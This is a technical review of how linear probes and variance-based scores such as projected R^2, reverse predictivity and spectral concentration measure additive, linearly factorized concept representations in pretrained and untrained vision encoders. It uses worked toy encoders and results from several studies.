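Additivity matters mainly because training data leave out most combinations of concepts. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. If features are additive, the features of a missing combination can be predicted from those of other combinations. For example, the features of a blue heart are those of a red heart plus those of a blue square minus those of a red square.

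The same paper proves that very few combinations are enough. For two concepts with $n$ values each, a researcher needs to see each value in only two combinations to build a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With 14 shapes and 14 colours, that is 28 combinations out of 196. Each observed combination gives an equation of the form "shape vector plus colour vector equals these features", and solving the equations recovers all the vectors. (The proof treats the $2n$ equations as independent, although one of them follows from the rest. This does no harm, because the proof also requires each concept's vectors to sum to zero.)

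The result assumes that the vectors are close to linearly independent. That is plausible for shapes or animals but not for sizes, whose vectors may all lie along one line.

In their later paper, Uselis and colleagues prove something in the other direction, that reliable generalisation to new combinations requires additive features. They imagine a researcher who trains one linear probe per concept on some of the combinations, and they ask for three properties:

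1. Divisibility: for every combination, there is some point in the feature space that the probes would assign to it.
2. Transferability: whichever permitted set of combinations the researcher trains on, the probes classify all combinations correctly.
3. Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted sets can be either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half of the total, or the much smaller sets that contain one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three properties hold, the features must be additive, and the changes that different concepts make to the features must be at right angles.

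The proof is easiest to follow with the small sets. Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and the probe's weights point along the shortest line between the two classes. In a small set, only one example differs from the rest in its value of concept $i$. As the only member of its class, it lies on the margin, where the probe's score is $+1$ or $-1$. Every combination is the lone example in some permitted set, and the probe is the same for all these sets because of stability. The score for concept $i$ is therefore $+1$ or $-1$ for every combination and doesn't depend on the other concepts.

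Comparing the sets around two neighbouring combinations shows that the shortest line between the classes joins two examples that differ only in concept $i$. Changing that concept always moves the features by the vector between these two examples, so the features are additive. The vectors for different concepts are at right angles because changing another concept doesn't change the score for concept $i$.

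If concept directions aren't at right angles, additivity does not guarantee that a probe will correctly classify a combination left out of its training data. An example is the encoder $(a + b,\; b)$, where $a$ is shape and $b$ is colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. It is additive, but its shape and colour directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, are 45 degrees apart. If the training data includes every combination except $a = 1$, $b = -1$, the widest-margin probe for shape has its boundary where the first output equals 1. The missing combination has a first output of 0, so the probe gets its shape wrong. If the missing combination is $a = b = -1$ instead, the widest-margin probe classifies all four correctly.

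The example also shows how demanding the theorem's premises are. They require success with every permitted training set, but a probing study has only one, so an encoder can do well in practice without the required geometry. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that additive features with right angles guarantee transfer from any of the permitted sets.

### From features to a score

Uselis and colleagues use a score they call projected $R^2$ to measure how close real encoders come to this geometry. They compute it in five steps.

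1. Subtract the mean from the features, then average them over all images that share a concept value. The average for "heart" is the estimate of the heart vector. In a balanced dataset, the contributions of colour, size and the other concepts cancel out.
2. Train one linear probe per concept, with a weight vector for each value, and collect all the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$.
3. Project the features onto the probe span, the subspace that these weight vectors span. Anything at right angles to all of them disappears.
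4. Whiten the result by rescaling its principal directions so that all of them have a variance of 1.
5. Add up the estimated vectors for each image and measure how much of the remaining variance the sums explain.

If $g_c$ stands for the projected and whitened features of combination $c$, $\bar{g}$ for their mean, and $u_{i,c_i}$ for the averages after the same transformations, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \left\lVert g_c - \bar{g} - \sum_i u_{i,c_i} \right\rVert^2}{\sum_c \left\lVert g_c - \bar{g} \right\rVert^2}$$

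A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce the features exactly.

The projection removes information that a pretrained encoder may hold beyond the concepts in the dataset. Because of such information, Uselis and colleagues (2025) reported $R^2$ only for networks they trained themselves. In the encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, for example, the background accounts for most of the variance, so $R^2$ without projection is only 0.18 (here equal to reverse predictivity), although shape and colour are perfectly additive. Projection removes the background and raises $R^2$ to 1.0.

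In real encoders, the projection removes most dimensions. The dSprites probes have 49 weight vectors, one per concept value, while the features of CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used model trained on captioned images, have 768 dimensions.

Whitening guards against the opposite error, a high score that comes from one dominant direction. Consider the encoder $(10a,\; ab)$. Its first output is shape, and its second is the product of shape and colour. Neither output correlates with colour, so a linear probe can't decode colour at all. Yet the first output has 100 of the 101 units of variance, and $R^2$ is 0.99. After whitening, both outputs count equally and $R^2$ drops to 0.5. (The projection doesn't help here. A colour probe trained on a finite sample has small random weights instead of none, so the probe span still includes both outputs.)

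Uselis and colleagues give two similar examples with simulated features. In one, the features are additive except for noise that differs between combinations, and whitening lowers the score from 0.813 to 0.509. In the other, the features contain no information about the second concept, and whitening lowers the score from 0.991 to 0.564. A middling score after whitening can therefore come from an encoder that leaves out a concept, which a reader can detect only if each probe's accuracy is reported with the score.

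Whitening can also exaggerate small departures from additivity. The encoder $(a,\; b,\; 0.01ab)$ is effectively additive, but whitening without projection enlarges its third output a hundredfold and lowers $R^2$ from almost exactly 1 to 0.67.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score. Uselis and colleagues constructed three-dimensional features for two concepts that linear classifiers separate perfectly, yet $R^2$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. A classifier makes no errors as long as each point is on the correct side of its boundaries, so points can shift without lowering accuracy, even if they no longer form parallelograms.

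### Scores of pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured more than two dozen encoders from three families. CLIP and SigLIP models learn from images with captions, and DINO models from images alone. They used the datasets dSprites, MPI3D (photographs of objects in varying positions) and PUG-Animal (rendered animals in front of different backgrounds).

Pretrained encoders had an $R^2$ of about 0.4 to 0.6, and an untrained CLIP-type network had an $R^2$ of 0.12 to 0.42. The ranges overlap slightly because the datasets differ, but the pretrained encoders scored higher on each dataset. Chance can't explain the untrained network's score. Averaging would fit some of the variation even if the features were pure noise, but the expected $R^2$ would be below 0.004 on all three datasets. Untrained layers evidently preserve some additive structure from the images, so training accounts only for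 the difference between the scores.

Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on new ones. Accuracy was higher for encoders with higher projected $R^2$ on all three datasets. This relationship held for training shares between 0.1% and 99.9%, although it was flatter where accuracy was near its ceiling.

Some of this relationship is built into the method, because both numbers depend on the same probes. The probes' scores completely determine the projected features, so those features are additive exactly when every probe's score is a sum of one term per concept. A probe whose score for "heart" varies unpredictably with colour and size lowers $R^2$ and is also likely to misclassify unfamiliar combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove a special case of this. If every probe gives one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent,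 there is a perfectly additive set of features that produces the same probe scores as the real ones.

The angle measurements don't share this weakness because they use the original feature space. The average absolute cosine between vectors for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the vectors in pretrained encoders are fairly close to perpendicular, though less so than random directions would be.

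The paper contrasts these figures with an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55 between vectors for values of the same concept. That comparison is less informative because centring causes some of the similarity. When a concept has only two values, such as object size in MPI3D, its two vectors are exact opposites after centring, so their absolute cosine is 1 in any encoder.

Many concepts needed few dimensions. In an OpenCLIP model, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the six size vectors of dSprites, and four directions did so for the ten vertical positions in MPI3D. This is consistent with a size direction or a position curve, but it also means that the independence assumption behind the two-combinations result fails for such concepts.

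### Tests that need no projection

The 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues are useful here because they judged pretrained encoders by their predictions for new combinations and didn't restrict the features to a probe span. The researchers tested four encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-L/14, on two concepts at a time. As in their proof, they recovered the vectors from two combinations per value, then used them to classify images with all the other combinations. Perfectly additive features with independent vectors would have given 100% accuracy.

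No encoder achieved that. All of them recognised the background in PUG-Animal with more than 90% accuracy, and on every dataset the best encoder exceeded 90% for at least one concept. CLIP was best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On MPI3D, all the encoders were nearly perfect on colour but worse on shape. So how additive the features are depends on the concept as well as the encoder, and a single $R^2$ for a whole dataset does not show this variation.

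Ordinary probes gave similar evidence. On irregular drawn figures with 14 shapes and 14 colours, linear probes on DINOv2 were 68% accurate on new combinations after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 86% accurate after training on 93%. If the features had been additive and their vectors independent, training on two combinations per value, or 14% of the total, would have been enough for perfect accuracy. A probe with two hidden layers improved from 70% to 95% over the same range, so some of the information was in a form that a linear probe can't use.

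The paper also followed how additivity develops in networks trained from scratch. When the training data included 25% to 75% of the combinations, linear probes could decode the concepts perfectly from a balanced dataset, but the networks classified only 60% to 80% of new combinations correctly. When it included more than 75%, $R^2$ rose above 0.8 and accuracy above 90% on most datasets. Enlarging the training set fourfold without adding combinations barely helped.

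This is better evidence for a link between additivity and generalisation than the comparison of pretrained encoders, since the architecture stayed the same and $R^2$ was computed on the full features. It still doesn't show that one causes the other, because additional combinations could raise both separately. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because the best checkpoint was chosen by its accuracy on the test set.

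### Interactions between the target concepts

The projection removes more than unrelated information. Trager and colleagues describe a standard decomposition for any encoder whose features depend only on the listed concepts. It splits the features uniquely into a mean, one term per concept, and interactions, which are terms that depend on two or more concepts jointly. Linear factorization means all the interactions are zero. For two concepts with two values each, the only possible interaction is a multiple of $ab$.

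In the encoder $(a,\; b,\; 2ab)$, the third output indicates whether shape and colour match in sign. It accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance, so the features are far from additive, with an $R^2$ of 0.33. But probes trained on all four combinations use only the first two outputs, so projection removes the third and raises $R^2$ to 1.0. The table compares the encoders used as examples so far, with probes trained on all combinations.

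| Encoder | Plain $R^2$ | Whitened only | Projected only | Projected and whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\; b,\; 3n)$ | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(10a,\; ab)$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| $(a,\; b,\; 0.01ab)$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(a,\; b,\; 2ab)$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the encoder with a large interaction looks the same as the one with an unrelated background. They behave very differently on new combinations. Suppose the researcher trains a shape probe on every combination except $a = b = -1$. For $(a, b, 2ab)$, the widest-margin probe has the score

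$$5h_1 - 4h_2 + 2h_3 + 4$$

This gives $+9$ for the two training combinations with $a = 1$ and $-9$ for the one with $a = -1$. The missing combination has the features $(-1, -1, 2)$ and scores $+7$, so the probe gets its shape wrong. By symmetry, the colour probe gets its colour wrong too. For encoders of the form $(a, b, m\,ab)$, both probes fail this way whenever $m$ is above about 0.71, that is, when the interaction accounts for more than a fifth of the variance.

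A background doesn't cause this problem if the researcher has images of the same three combinations with both light and dark backgrounds. The widest-margin probes for $(a, b, 3n)$ then give the third output no weight and classify the fourth combination correctly. More images of those three combinations can't remove the effect of an interaction, because the interaction is the same in every image of a given combination.

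A projected $R^2$ of 1.0 therefore means only that the part of the features the probes use is additive. The rest of the representation may not be, and the theorem about generalisation concerns the full features. Kutluozen and colleagues likewise argue that curved structure outside the probe's directions matters for transfer to new combinations.

There is a good argument for projection when the probes are fixed in advance. CLIP can classify images without a trained probe by comparing image features with the features of texts such as "A picture of a large object". Interactions at right angles to all the text vectors don't affect these comparisons. Trager and colleagues prove a related result, that two concepts contribute independently to the relative probabilities of a model's outputs exactly when their interactions are at right angles to the differences between the output vectors.

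Uselis and colleagues also ran this version, on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with a noun and an adjective. Encoders with a higher projected $R^2$ were again more accurate. On ImageNet-AO, the untrained network scored below 0.1, not much above the value of about 0.05 that pure noise would give with 160 concept values and only 3,243 images. The objection applies to probes trained on a subset of combinations, because training can bring the interactions into the weights.

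This worry applies in practice to the three main datasets, which each contain exactly one image per combination of the labelled values. In dSprites, for example, 10 colours, 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 orientations and 10 values for each position coordinate make up all 180,000 images. Nothing else varies, apart from camera noise in the photographs of MPI3D. There is no independent background for the projection to remove, so any non-additive part of the features must be an interaction between the target concepts. An encoder might represent how many pixels the figure covers, which depends on its shape and size together. A researcher may not care about that property, but it is still a departure from linear factorization.

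The score also depends on which combinations the probes are trained on. In $(a, b, 2ab)$, probes trained on all four combinations give a projected and whitened $R^2$ of 1.0. With only three of the four, the probes' weights include the third output, so the projection keeps some of the interaction and the score is 0.52. Uselis and colleagues similarly found that the score in real encoders increased with the share of combinations used to train the probes, with the largest jump as that share approached 100%. They take this as a sign that the values they report, which come from smaller shares, aren't inflated. The example suggests that it is also a sign of interactions, which the probes learn to ignore only when trained on nearly all combinations. Either way, scores from different training shares aren't comparable.

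Uselis and colleagues examined what the sums leave unexplained and found it spread over many directions, with none dominant. They concluded that this remainder has no particular structure. But they examined it after whitening, which limits the variance in every direction to 1, so no part of the remainder could have stood out by much. The remainder would also be spread over many directions if it came from many distinct interactions between concepts.

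Averaging the features over several images of each combination removes the background and keeps the interactions, provided everything else varies independently. The researcher then computes the plain $R^2$ from these averages, without projection. The background in $(a, b, 3n)$ averages out, so the score is 1.0. The interaction in $(a, b, 2ab)$ remains, so the score stays at 0.33.

Without whitening, a dominant concept could again hide a missing one, as in the encoder $(10a, ab)$. In a balanced dataset, the explained variance is exactly the sum of one share per concept, so the researcher can report each share separately. For this encoder, the shares are 0.99 for shape and 0 for colour.

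## Measuring how much of the encoder the concepts occupy

Projection and averaging remove information unrelated to the target concepts before the researcher computes a score. Kutluozen and colleagues keep that information and measure how much of the features' variance it accounts for.

A linear probe can be perfectly accurate whether the concepts linearly account for most of the variance in the features or only a small part of it. Suppose the concepts are the horizontal and vertical position of an object. One encoder might place all the possible positions on a nearly flat sheet in feature space, so that position accounts for almost all the variation in the features. Another might compute hundreds of nonlinear functions of the image, some weighted sum of which equals the horizontal position. The sheet is then strongly curved in directions that the probe ignores, and position accounts linearly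 for only a small part of the variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model. They write the features as

$$h = A c + \mu + e$$

where $c$ lists the concept values as numbers, the columns of $A$ are the directions in which the features change with each concept, $\mu$ is a constant, and $e$ is whatever remains, uncorrelated with $c$. Any encoder fits this equation, since a regression always produces such an $A$ and $e$. A linear world model is an encoder for which $e$ has little variance compared with $Ac$.

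### Why random features are often enough

The accuracy of probes on untrained networks has a mathematical explanation. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) passed data through random nonlinear functions and trained only a linear model on the results, as a substitute for slower nonlinear methods. Their 2008 paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, bounded the error of such models in terms of the number of random functions and training examples.

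The method works for the same reason that opinion polls do. Take random waves $\cos(w^\top x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are random. We can express a smooth function of the input, such as the position of a large object, as a weighted average over all possible waves. An encoder with $d$ random outputs provides a sample of $d$ waves, and a weighted sum over the sample comes close to the average over all of them. In the version that Kutluozen and colleagues prove, the expected squared error for $k$ concepts is at most

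$$\frac{k K^2 R^2}{d}$$

Here $K$ is the largest value a random function can take, and $R$ measures how complicated the concepts are for functions of this type. Doubling the number of outputs halves the bound.

The theorem shows that good weights exist, but a probe still needs enough examples to find them. The constant $R$ can also be enormous. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that random features can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) shows a similar weakness for functions that apply one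 function to the output of another.

The result depends on the concept. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates candidate drug molecules and an untrained copy of it. On 32,054 molecules, the untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586.

Kutluozen and colleagues got a more mixed result when they probed the vision encoder DINOv3-B/16 on drawings of a single face. The random features of an untrained copy were enough to decode large, simple properties, namely the face's position, size and skin colour, with an $R^2$ above 0.85. Training mattered for small parts such as the eyes and mouth, where the untrained copy reached at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the pretrained encoder.

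### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

The main measure comes from brain research. Neuroscientists usually judge a network as a model of the visual system by how well its units predict the activity of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also tested how well neurons predict a network's units, using neurons from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' activity, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons.

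Because a limited sample of neurons might predict any large system badly, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, which worked about equally well in both directions. The images were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object and 300 restyled versions, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). In related work, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) found that the units that neurons predicted best were also better at predicting how well humans and macaques told objects apart.

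Kutluozen and colleagues use concepts as the predictors instead of neurons. They fit a linear map from the concepts to the features and compute

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{A}c - \hat{\mu} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{\mu}$ are the fitted values and $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the features. The ordinary probe's $R^2$, which measures prediction from features to concepts, is then the forward $R^2$.

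A few concepts can't explain all the variance of features that vary in many directions. If the concepts contain $r$ linearly independent numbers, a linear map can spread them over at most $r$ directions. The most it could explain is the variance along the $r$ largest principal directions:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio $R^2_{\text{rev}}/C_r$ is the share of the ceiling that the concepts reach.

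An experiment on a network trained on unlabelled images shows why a ceiling is necessary. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a training penalty that made the network's variance fall off faster from one principal direction to the next. The share of the network's variance that macaque neurons predicted rose from 12% to 29%, although no brain data was used in training. The paper's combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, implies that the share of the neurons' variance that the network predicted fell from about half to about a third, a loss the paper calls modest.

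### Spectral concentration and transfer

Spectral concentration measures whether the concepts lie along the leading principal directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The researcher keeps the top $r$ principal components, whitens them, and averages the share of each that is linear in the concepts:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2_i$$

where $R^2_i$ is that share for component $i$. The number of components matters, because whitening gives even tiny components full weight. With many more than $r$ of them, the score would be low for a nearly perfect linear world model too.

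For the encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, reverse $R^2$ is 2/11, or 0.18. The two largest principal directions have variances 9 and 1, so the ceiling on reverse $R^2$ is 10/11, or 0.91. The concepts reach a fraction 0.20 of that ceiling. The first component is entirely background and the second is a combination of shape and colour, so spectral concentration is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. The table compares this encoder with three others.

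| Encoder | Reverse $R^2$ | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\; b,\; 3n)$ | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $(a,\; b,\; 0.5n)$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(a,\; b,\; 0.9n_1, \dots, 0.9n_9)$ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(10a,\; ab)$ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The third encoder has nine independent nuisances, each slightly weaker than the concepts. Shape and colour are its two leading directions and reach the ceiling, but they explain only 22% of the variance. A high share of the ceiling therefore doesn't mean the concepts dominate, so the raw value has to be reported with it. Reverse predictivity can't replace the ordinary probe, since the last encoder scores 0.99 even though colour can't be linearly decoded from it.

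For the transfer test, the researcher trains a probe under one condition, such as a visual style, and applies it under another. If $w_1$ is the probe from the first condition, the score is the correlation

$$\rho_{1 \to 2} = \mathrm{corr}\!\left(w_1^\top h^{(2)},\; c^{(2)}\right)$$

where $h^{(2)}$ and $c^{(2)}$ are the features and concept values in the second. A low score doesn't prove that the concept moves the features differently in the two conditions. Suppose the features are $(c + n,\, n)$ in one style and $(c - n,\, n)$ in the other. The concept direction is $(1, 0)$ in both. A probe from the first style has weights $(1, -1)$, so in the second it outputs $c - 2n$, which has a correlation of only 0.45 with the concept when $c$ and $n$ are independent and have equal variance.

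### A simulation with known concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measures on small two-layer networks whose concepts were two random numbers. They turned these numbers into 256 random waves, which they used as the network's input. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two numbers through a final linear layer, with or without weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks weights.

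Forward $R^2$ was close to 1 for untrained networks with about 100 or more outputs. With 1,024 outputs, it was 1.000 for the networks trained with or without weight decay. Reverse $R^2$ was 0.9935 for the networks trained with weight decay, 0.7841 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained networks. The untrained value probably reflects the input, because a linear map from the two numbers already explained 25% of the variance of the waves.

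The researchers suggest that weight decay works through the final layer. That layer needs large weights to read a concept from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the concepts into directions with more variance. But the penalty applied to every weight in the network. At the learning rate they used, the penalty alone would shrink a weight to about 2% of its initial value over the 2,000 training steps. It could therefore have raised reverse $R^2$ by erasing random structure that the task didn't need, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

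Without weight decay, the network still reached about 99% of its ceiling, much like the encoder with nine weak nuisances. Spectral concentration was close to 1 for both kinds of trained network, but it was 0.71 even for untrained networks of this width, so by itself it is weak evidence that a wide network has been trained.

### Drawn scenes in two styles

For pretrained encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues made SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each of 10,000 layouts appears in an underwater style and a Western style. The target concepts are the twelve position coordinates of the people and animals.

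In these scenes, the positions explained only 0.18 of the variance in DINOv3-B/16's features, against 0.02 in an untrained copy. In the underwater style, they reached 0.35 of the ceiling, compared with 0.05 without training. The variance they explained was also more concentrated in the pretrained encoder, where the top 17 principal components contained 90% of it. Untrained copies needed 55 to 59 components to reach the same share.

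The forward comparison depended heavily on the probe's penalty. With a fixed penalty, forward $R^2$ was 0.88 for the pretrained encoder and 0.33 for the untrained one. Tuning the penalty for each encoder raised these values to 0.91 and 0.66, but barely changed reverse $R^2$. The fixed penalty had restrained the untrained encoder's probes more because its features had much less variance.

The table gives tuned results for three sizes of DINOv3, averaged over the two styles, with the untrained value after the slash. Its last row uses the images themselves, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

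| Source of features | Number of features | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 3,072 | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 |

Probes decoded the positions somewhat better from larger models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance. Width alone doesn't explain the smaller share, since the share stayed at about 0.02 in the untrained networks as width increased. A plausible reason is that larger models represent more properties of the scene besides position, although three models from one family are little evidence for a general rule. Forward $R^2$ in the untrained networks rose with size, as the random-features result predicts.

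The pixel row weakens the case that pretraining organised the features around position. Pretrained DINOv3-B/16 scored far higher than its untrained copy, but its reverse $R^2$ was only slightly above that of the pixels, and its share of the ceiling was lower than theirs. The positions can also be decoded almost perfectly from the pixels. Pixels are a familiar example of the curved case, because an object moving across an image covers different pixels at each point, so the image as a whole follows a curved path. Averaging DINOv3-B/16's features over all patches, instead of using its single summary vector, raised its reverse $R^2$ to 0.284 and its share of the ceiling to 0.47.

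In the transfer test, these averaged features correlated with the positions at 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained encoder, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. The gap between the encoders was about the same in both cases (0.41 and 0.42), and Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the contribution of pretraining doesn't depend on style. This conclusion applies only to the gap, and the pretrained encoder's own probes still lost much of their accuracy across styles, where the squared correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

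Transfer also varied between encoders. CLIP-B/16 scored 0.34, barely above the 0.31 of its untrained copy. For DINOv3-B/16's summary vector, the researchers rescaled the transferred probe's output to suit the new style. The probe then explained 16% of the variance in the positions when transferred one way and 31% the other way, compared with at most 2% for the untrained encoder. The two styles therefore share some of the same directions, and more so than in a random network.

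### Photographs and simple benchmarks

The pretrained encoders again scored well above their untrained copies on 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labeled with 40 attributes. The attributes reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling in pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and CLIP-B/16, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in the untrained copies. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 with pretraining and 0.02 to 0.03 without. The raw-pixel comparison did not include these photographs, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over random weights would remain after accounting for raw pixels.

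On benchmarks that show a single object, untrained encoders often had a higher reverse $R^2$ than pretrained ones. Each cell gives the pretrained value, then the average for untrained copies.

| Dataset and encoder | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites, CLIP-B/16 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
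| 3D Shapes, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP-B/16 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D, CLIP-B/16 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the high untrained scores to the images. A few properties, such as position, size and colour, cause much of the variation in the pixels, and therefore also in the output of a random network that stays close to its input. In 3D Shapes, which shows coloured objects in a coloured room, the concepts explain 84% of the variance in the raw pixels.

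On dSprites, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 has a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and a forward $R^2$ of 0.16, and so resembles the encoder $(10a, ab)$. Most of the untrained model's variance lies along one or two directions. If one of these directions followed image brightness, for example, it would be largely linear in the size of the figure and carry little information about the other concepts. A high reverse $R^2$ therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything, and Kutluozen and colleagues treat their measures as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a linear world model.

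### How the choice of concepts affects the share

Reverse $R^2$ depends on the list of concepts as well as the encoder. For the encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, adding background to the list raises the score from 0.18 to 1. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low score whether the encoder is a mix of nonlinear functions or is perfectly linear in more concepts than they listed.

SVG-World partly avoids this ambiguity because only twenty numbers vary within a style: the twelve positions, and each person's facing direction and skin hue. Whatever the positions don't explain must come from facing and hue, from curvature, or from interactions between these properties. The same reasoning doesn't apply to CelebA, because photographs of faces vary in far more than 40 ways.

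Reverse $R^2$ also depends on how the researcher codes a concept as numbers. An encoder that places an angle $\theta$ on a circle, with outputs $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, represents the angle without loss. Reverse $R^2$ is 1 if the researcher codes the angle as a sine and cosine pair, but only $3/\pi^2$, about 0.30, if the researcher codes it as one number between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

How Kutluozen and colleagues coded the properties affected their benchmark results. For DINOv3-B/16 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained encoder's reverse $R^2$ was 0.56 lower than the untrained encoder's when they coded cyclic properties as sine and cosine pairs, but 0.08 higher when they coded every property as a single number. The difference changed sign across the three codings they tried for two of the six combinations of encoder and benchmark.

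A small share of variance also doesn't mean a concept is unimportant to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, used essentially the same measure on networks trained to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly.

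*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained about 5%. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the share of variance depended partly on the order of learning, even though the network had to report both equally. The measures can also give low scores to concepts in superposition, where many directions may each have little variance.

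### Counting or discarding the extra information

Reverse predictivity (reverse $R^2$) measures how much of the encoder's variation the listed concepts account for linearly, so any information beyond those concepts lowers the score. The projected $R^2$ of Uselis and colleagues tests whether the concepts combine additively in the part of the features that the probes use, and it ignores the rest.

The purpose of the study determines which question matters. Someone who builds a shape probe for new combinations can reasonably discard an independent background. But someone who wants to find similar images by the distance between their features needs to account for it. In $(a, b, 3n)$, changing the background moves the features by 6, while changing both shape and colour moves them by only 2.8. A red square is therefore closer to a blue heart on the same background than to another red square on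 a different one, and a score that discards the background would be misleading.

The two approaches can also rank encoders in opposite orders. On dSprites, projected $R^2$ was higher for pretrained encoders than for an untrained CLIP-type network, while reverse $R^2$ was much higher for the untrained DINOv3-B/16 than for the pretrained one. The studies used different untrained networks and different versions of the dataset, so these results are only loosely comparable. But the two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because reverse $R^2$ is higher when an encoder has one dominant direction that is linear in a single concept, and the whitening in projected $R^2$ removes that advantage.

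## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses a concept, and neither does a large share of the variance. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can train a model on a task that doesn't need the concept and check whether a probe still finds it. They can also edit the features of an existing model and measure the effect on its output.

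### Properties the task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They probed the networks' sentence features for the tense of the main verb. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a subset in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task.

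Training a network only on past-tense sentences made almost no difference to how accurately a probe could detect tense. In a recurrent network that averages its features over the words, the probe was 82.8% accurate after the network was trained on past-tense sentences alone and 82.9% accurate after it was trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues made the same comparison for tense, subject number and object number (singular or plural) in four types of network. The largest gap across the twelve comparisons was 2.6 percentage points.

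Much of the information about tense came from the networks' word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, its accuracy hardly depended on whether tense varied in the training data.

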